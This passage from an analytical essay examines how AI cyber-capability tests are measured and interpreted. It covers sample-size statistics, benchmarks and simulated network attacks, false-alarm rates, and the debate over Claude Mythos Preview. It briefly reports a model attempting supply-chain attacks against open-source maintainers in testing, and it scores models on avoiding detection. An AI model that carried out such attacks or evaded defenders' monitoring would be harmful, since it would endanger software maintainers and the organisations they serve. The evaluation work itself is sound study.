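Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of flaws the two models found, and n is the number of flaws each model was tested on. The standard error is √(0.25/60 + 0.24/60) = 0.090, or nine percentage points. The ten-point gain is therefore only 1.1 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 27% of the time. Researchers usually require a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, which would occur by chance 5% of the time.

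By that standard, a test with 60 flaws per model would miss a real ten-point gain about four times in five. The number of flaws each model needs for an 80% chance of detecting a gain is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

| True change in the share found | Flaws needed per model |
|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 1,562 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 |
| 50% to 70% | 91 |
| 50% to 80% | 36 |

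Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of flaws needed. Few small companies have 385 confirmed flaws that no developer has seen. With nine flaws, as in *Will It Mythos?*, the standard error of a single score near 50% is 17 points, so only a very large difference between two models would be evidence that one is better. Even 100 tasks are often too few. The top three models on BB Arena in late November 2026 had solved 22, 21 and 21 systems, which is no evidence that the first is better than the other two.

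Running each model three times on the same 60 flaws reduces uncertainty less than running it once on 180 different flaws. If results varied as much between runs as Walker's did, three runs would reduce the standard error by only about a tenth, because most of the uncertainty comes from which flaws happen to be in the set.

Testing both models on the same flaws helps much more, because the tester can then ignore the flaws that both found or both missed and look only at the rest. Suppose the newer model finds eight flaws that the older one missed and misses two that the older one found. The scores are still 50% and 60%, but the chance of a split at least this uneven between equally good models is 11% instead of 27%. If the newer model finds everything the older one found and six more, the chance is 3%. If the models disagree as often as in the eight-to-two example, a paired test needs about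 130 flaws rather than 385 to detect a ten-point gain reliably.

The same arithmetic applies when a test shows no improvement. If two models each find half of 60 flaws and the tester does not pair the results, the newer one could be up to 18 points better or worse. Small private tests are therefore good at detecting a leap like the one ZeroPath saw with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but poor at ruling out steady progress. If each release added five points, a company testing on 100 flaws would probably see no convincing improvement from one release to the next. Comparing the newest model with the one from four releases earlier would usually reveal the 20-point gain.

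## Security testing as a check on general ability

Dean Valentine's private tests of security work could detect only large gains. Since 2025, governments, developers and the maintainers of widely used software have produced far more evidence, and nearly all of it points to fast improvement. How much this evidence implies about general ability depends on how closely each test resembles real security work and on what developers trained their models to do.

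### From puzzles to live software

The least realistic tests are capture-the-flag puzzles. The organisers build a small system with a deliberate weakness and hide a piece of text, the flag, behind it, so a program can score attempts by checking for that text. Cybench collects 40 such puzzles from four professional-level contests, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all of them in Anthropic's tests in April 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level puzzles in a set sorted by difficulty before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time a year later. But anyone attempting a puzzle knows it has a solution, while someone reading ordinary code doesn't know whether there is a weakness to find.

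Other benchmarks use known flaws in real software. CVE-Bench has 40 web applications with published flaws. OpenAI runs 34 of them without giving the model the source code or a description of the flaw. CyberGym has 1,507 past flaws. The model gets a description of each one and must crash the faulty version of the program without crashing the repaired version.

Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym in April 2026, compared with 66.6% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses a revised figure of 74% for Opus 4.6, which reduces the gap from 16.5 points to about nine. Epoch AI also suspects that CyberGym is close to saturated, because the instructions don't make clear that the described flaw must cause the crash. The flaws are also old, so their fixes may be in the training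 data, as with SWE-bench.

A model given a description of the flaw doesn't have to find it. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the CyberGym paper, in which a search for new flaws produced 759 crashes but only nine that people could confirm as previously unknown flaws. Several crashes can have the same cause, so this is not a false-alarm rate, but it shows how much checking remains after a program records a success.

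The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, came closer to real work. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in large open-source programs, and seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair them without human help. Together the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws. At the semi-final a year earlier, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws. Both the models and the teams' software, which combined language models with older bug-finding tools, had improved since then, so the contest can't show how much of the gain came from the models.

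The most realistic evidence is a model's discovery of previously unknown flaws in software that people use, once the maintainers have confirmed them. The model can't have memorised these flaws, and the maintainers have no stake in its score. However, nobody knows how many flaws there were to find, so we can't calculate what percentage the model found.

| Test | Task | High recent score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
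| Cybench | Contest puzzles | Mythos Preview, 100% | April 2026 |
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | Mythos Preview, 83.1% | April 2026 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a long simulated attack | Claude Mythos 5, 36.7% | June 2026 |
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in a browser component | GPT-6 Astra, 100% | September 2026 |
| Zero Energy | Take over a simulated company network | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 runs | December 2026 |

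Gooding reports the ExploitBench score in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In August, the Chinese developer Z.ai claimed the best CyberGym result for its GLM-5.3. Of the tests in the table, only CyScenarioBench, which the security company Irregular built, clearly had room for improvement at the last score. Mythos Preview had completed 29.2% of runs on that test, and Claude Opus 4.8 had completed 16.6%.

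### Simulated company networks

Attacking a company takes many steps in a row, which puzzles that test one skill at a time don't measure. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must work through alone. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. On individual puzzles it was not far ahead of other recent models, so its main advantage was in linking steps together.

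The Last Ones had weak defences and a route that AISI had planted. Zero Energy, which AISI first used that autumn, has stronger security controls and no planted route. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its design also went through a security review. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median cost per success |
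|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 12 of 12 | $168 |

The underlying gain could be smaller than the jump from no successes to twelve out of twelve suggests. A run counts only if the model completes the whole attack, and small improvements at each step multiply over a long attack. AISI also thinks that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or better prompts. A model with a true success rate of 78% would win all twelve runs about one time in 20. More importantly, all twelve runs took place on the same network, so they show reliability only on that network.

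The conditions also favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. AISI took five months to build the network, and some news reports wrongly presented this as the time people needed to do what AI had done in five hours.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but had no success against fully hardened targets. This is compatible with AISI's result if Irregular's hardest targets had defences that Zero Energy lacked. Both tests are evidence of a large improvement since the spring, but neither shows that a model can successfully attack a well-defended company whose staff respond.

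### How fast the cyber time horizon is growing

AISI also applies METR's time-horizon method to security tasks, using an 80% success rate. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Several groups have estimated how long such a horizon takes to double:

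| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Lyptus Research, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| METR's software tasks since late 2024, as AISI calculates it | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

The Lyptus figure, from *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, uses a 50% success rate. AISI's February estimate does not depend much on any one model, since leaving any one out gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes a security adviser who attributes a rounder figure of four months to AISI.

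When AISI published its estimate in May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it gave no new doubling time. Its tasks had become too easy, as Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest, which take an expert eight to 12 hours. Experts had also estimated the length of most tasks instead of timing someone doing them.

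Each horizon depends on how much text the model may read and write. AISI limits this to 2.5 million tokens per task so that older and newer models are comparable. Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex a limit of 10 million tokens on the tasks it had previously failed, and the model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. AISI says recent models gain the most from a higher limit, so its own limit probably leads it to underestimate both the horizons and how fast they are growing.

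### How far open-weight models trail

Developers can restrict access to a model they host, but not to one that anyone can download. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed the best downloadable model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the leading closed models on its index of security benchmarks. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

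The security gaps also matter for the debate about generalisation. On Epoch AI's general index, open models trailed by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. If security skill simply followed general ability, the gap in security should be about the same. A longer gap might mean that the leading American developers put extra effort into security. But the estimates cover different months and models, and a difference of two or three months could easily be noise.

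Six months is a short time for defenders. The security writer Tom Uren argued in June that open models had made the debate over Mythos irrelevant, because nobody could restrict such abilities to trusted users for long (Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). His argument concerns policy and holds whether or not Anthropic described its model accurately.

### XBOW's first place on HackerOne

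HackerOne is a platform where outsiders report security flaws to companies, only some of which pay for valid reports. In June 2025 the start-up XBOW announced that its AI system had reached first place in HackerOne's American ranking, above every human.

Critics replied that the ranking counts reputation points, not money earned, and that most of XBOW's reports had gone to unpaid programmes. The best human testers tend to work on programmes that pay well, so the unpaid ones probably have more easy-to-find flaws left. An automated system can also collect points by sending far more reports than a person could write.

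XBOW's own figures allow a better assessment than the ranking does. It had sent about 1,060 reports, and companies had reached a verdict on roughly 890:

- 433 described new and valid flaws (49%).
- 208 described flaws that somebody had already reported (23%).
- 245 needed no repair or did not apply (28%).

Nearly three-quarters of the assessed reports were therefore about something real. XBOW's staff had checked the reports before sending them, as HackerOne requires for automated tools, so the system's record without their help would have been worse. The system clearly found real flaws in live websites only three months after Valentine's complaint. The claim to first place was true, but it was poor evidence that AI had overtaken the best human testers.

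### Why false alarms decide whether a scanner is useful

Real flaws are rare, so even a scanner that seldom makes mistakes can bury them in false alarms. Take a program with 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a real flaw, and a model that finds eight of the ten. The share of its reports that are true is:

true share = flaws found / (flaws found + false-alarm rate × number of sound functions)

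With 9,990 sound functions, the false-alarm rate makes an enormous difference:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of reports that are true | Reports to read per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 999 | 0.8% | 126 |
| 1% | 100 | 7% | 13 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 44% | 2 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 89% | 1 |

If an engineer needs half an hour for each report, reading the reports takes 54 hours for the model with a 1% false-alarm rate and nine hours for the model with a 0.1% rate, though both find the same eight flaws. Many teams would switch off the first model and use the second every day. Finding more flaws helps much less than lowering the false-alarm rate. A model that caught all ten flaws at a 1% rate would still be wrong in 91% of its reports.

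A drop in false alarms could turn a useless security tool into a useful one while barely changing its score on an ordinary benchmark. Suppose a test has equal numbers of flawed and sound functions, and the score is the share that the model classifies correctly. If the model catches 80% of the flawed functions and has a 1% false-alarm rate, it scores 89.5%, the average of 80% and 99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises the score only to 89.95%.

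Public benchmarks could therefore suggest a plateau just as security firms notice a big change. Models could also improve a lot on benchmarks without becoming useful, if they found more flaws but raised just as many false alarms. In ZeroPath's test, Opus 4.6 flagged more than a third of the repaired functions, which shows how far a model could be from the rates in the table. Repaired functions closely resemble flawed ones, though, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary code should be lower.

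The same scanner also looks worse on cleaner software. If earlier tools had already removed nine of the ten flaws and the model found the last one, only 9% of its reports would be true at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, instead of 44%. Two scanners can be compared fairly only if both search the same version of the same code.

A bug report can also be correct but not worth reading. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, reports that 41 of the 45 findings from one AI scanner (91%) were real problems, but most were trivial and users had never run into them. He says the project may reconsider taking part if this continues. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote. Once false alarms are rare, maintainers' time becomes the limit, so a model has to judge which flaws matter.

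### Whether Mythos surpasses most experts

In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and presented Mythos Preview as proof. It gave the model only to selected companies, through Project Glasswing. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, a later Anthropic report, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the model's skill at exploiting flaws "a step-change" and say they were most worried by its ability to turn separate flaws into a complete attack.

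Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and the evidence for a leap is much stronger for exploiting. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead. Some people had concluded that the two models were about equal, based partly on tests of an earlier version of Mythos. In AISI's tests, the later version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for both the earlier version and GPT-5.5.

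The most favourable account of Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws comes from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Mozilla said that Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of the model had identified. A search with Opus 4.6 earlier that year had led to fixes for 22. These numbers do not measure the models' relative skill, because Mozilla and Anthropic did not search the same code with the same effort both times. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. This judgement comes closest to supporting Anthropic's comparison with human experts.

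Epoch AI found a similar problem in the wider figures. Across 21 well-known organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Project Glasswing also included up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and a company that spends three times as much on searching may well find three times as many flaws with the old model. Palo Alto Networks, a participant, said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it credited OpenAI's models as well as Mythos.

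curl is the main case on the other side. Mythos found one low-severity vulnerability there and raised four false alarms, and Stenberg saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier AI tools. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* he called Anthropic's announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Epoch AI suggests that earlier tools had already found nearly everything Mythos could have found.

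Later discoveries suggest that curl still had many vulnerabilities when Mythos searched it. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the search led to fixes for 18 more vulnerabilities in a single release. Four were of medium severity, and one had been in the code for 25 years, so it was there when Mythos searched. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, then announced 22 more fixes for October, including one for "a rather significant flaw". Some of these flaws may have been introduced after the search, but Mythos missed at least one serious enough to need a fix, and probably many. A single search is a weak test of a model whose results vary from run to run, but the result at curl is evidence against Mythos finding almost every vulnerability.

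Other sceptics question how new the ability was. AISLE, which sells a rival scanner, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to promote Mythos. Recognising a flaw in a selected passage of code is much easier than finding it in a whole program, and the number of flaws recognised means little without the false-alarm rate. Gebru and Bender treat the Mythos announcement as the start of a run of inflated claims in 2026. However, AISI's own tests also found a clear advance in exploitation, so those results don't depend on Anthropic's word.

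Mythos may have improved most at avoiding false alarms. Epoch AI notes that curl's maintainers and Cloudflare, an internet company that tried the model, both remarked on how few it raised. The four false alarms at curl concerned supposed vulnerabilities, and a scanner's other reports can still describe real bugs. A model that can exploit a suspected flaw can confirm that it is real before reporting it, so getting better at exploiting flaws makes the model's searches more useful even if it notices no more of them.

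Anthropic was therefore right that Mythos was a large advance, at least in exploiting software flaws. Nobody has properly tested whether it surpasses most experts at finding them. A proper test would give experts and the model the same unfamiliar code and equal time, then have maintainers judge the reports without knowing whether a person or the model wrote them.

### Transfer from coding or targeted training

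Security is less separate from programming than Valentine's argument requires. Both involve reading code closely, using tools and working out why a program behaves as it does. A computer can also check many security results automatically, such as whether a program crashes, so developers can use security tasks in reinforcement learning just as they use programming tasks. If models improved at security because of such training, the gains are evidence about what developers chose to work on, whereas gains from training on other tasks are evidence of generalisation, though perhaps only to closely related tasks.

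Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for its security skills, which it attributed to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Z.ai said of GLM-5.3 that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as it increased post-training, according to an announcement quoted in Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results…* (2026). Z.ai reported that the model did more than twice as well as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploitation. Both models have the same pretrained base, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), so pretraining cannot explain the difference. But Z.ai's remark does not show how many security tasks the extra post-training included.

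Mythos also improved in fields that have little to do with security. *Claude Mythos Preview* (Bennett, 2026) reports that Mythos scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, against 42.3% for Opus 4.6. Security exercises could hardly have caused that gain, so something broader must have changed. The model's reasoning may have improved generally, or Anthropic may have trained harder on several kinds of checkable task at once.

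The similar doubling times for security and software tasks, 4.7 and 4.2 months, also suggest a common cause. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* similarly notes that several developers' models improved at roughly the same time. If broad advances are responsible, cyber risk may rise even when nobody trains a model for attacks. But competition could produce the same pattern, since OpenAI has made a specialised security version of GPT-5.5 and rivals who want the same customers have reason to work on the same skills.

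Irregular's detailed scores are harder to explain by a uniform rise in ability. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate on separate challenges changed as follows:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

The skill with the most room to improve hardly improved. It is also the skill furthest from programming, and developers have little commercial reason to train it. This result fits coding gains that spread only to nearby skills, or training aimed at particular security tasks. It fits less well with a general improvement in every skill, although a single comparison between two models can't rule that out.

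Models most likely improved at security because their better coding and longer independent work carried over, and because developers then added security training. This is at most evidence that ability generalised to a neighbouring field, not that models are improving as quickly at work that computers cannot check, such as the judgement tasks on which METR found that models did badly.

A developer could settle much of this by training two copies of a pretrained model on the same programming tasks, and training only one of them on security tasks as well. Suppose the original model solves 20% of a new set of security problems, the copy trained only on programming solves 60%, and the other copy solves 70%. Transfer from programming would then account for 40 of the 50 points gained. If the programming-only copy solved just 30%, transfer would account for 10. Outsiders could run this experiment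 on a smaller scale with an open-weight model, but the result might not hold for frontier models.

Other evidence would help even if developers kept their training data secret:

| Evidence | If the gains are mostly transfer | If they are mostly targeted training |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the security tasks used in training | Few tasks | Many tasks, similar to the tests |
| Kinds of flaw absent from that list | Improve about as much as the rest | Improve much less |
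| Security work that people must judge, such as reviewing a design before anyone writes code | Improves too | Stays nearly flat |
| Developers that do no security training | Keep pace when their coding improves | Fall behind |

The flaws Valentine cared about most would suit the second and third rows, because software doesn't crash when it shows a customer someone else's order. A useful study would give successive models the same budget to search for such flaws in unfamiliar software, and ask the people who run that software to judge every report, including the false alarms.
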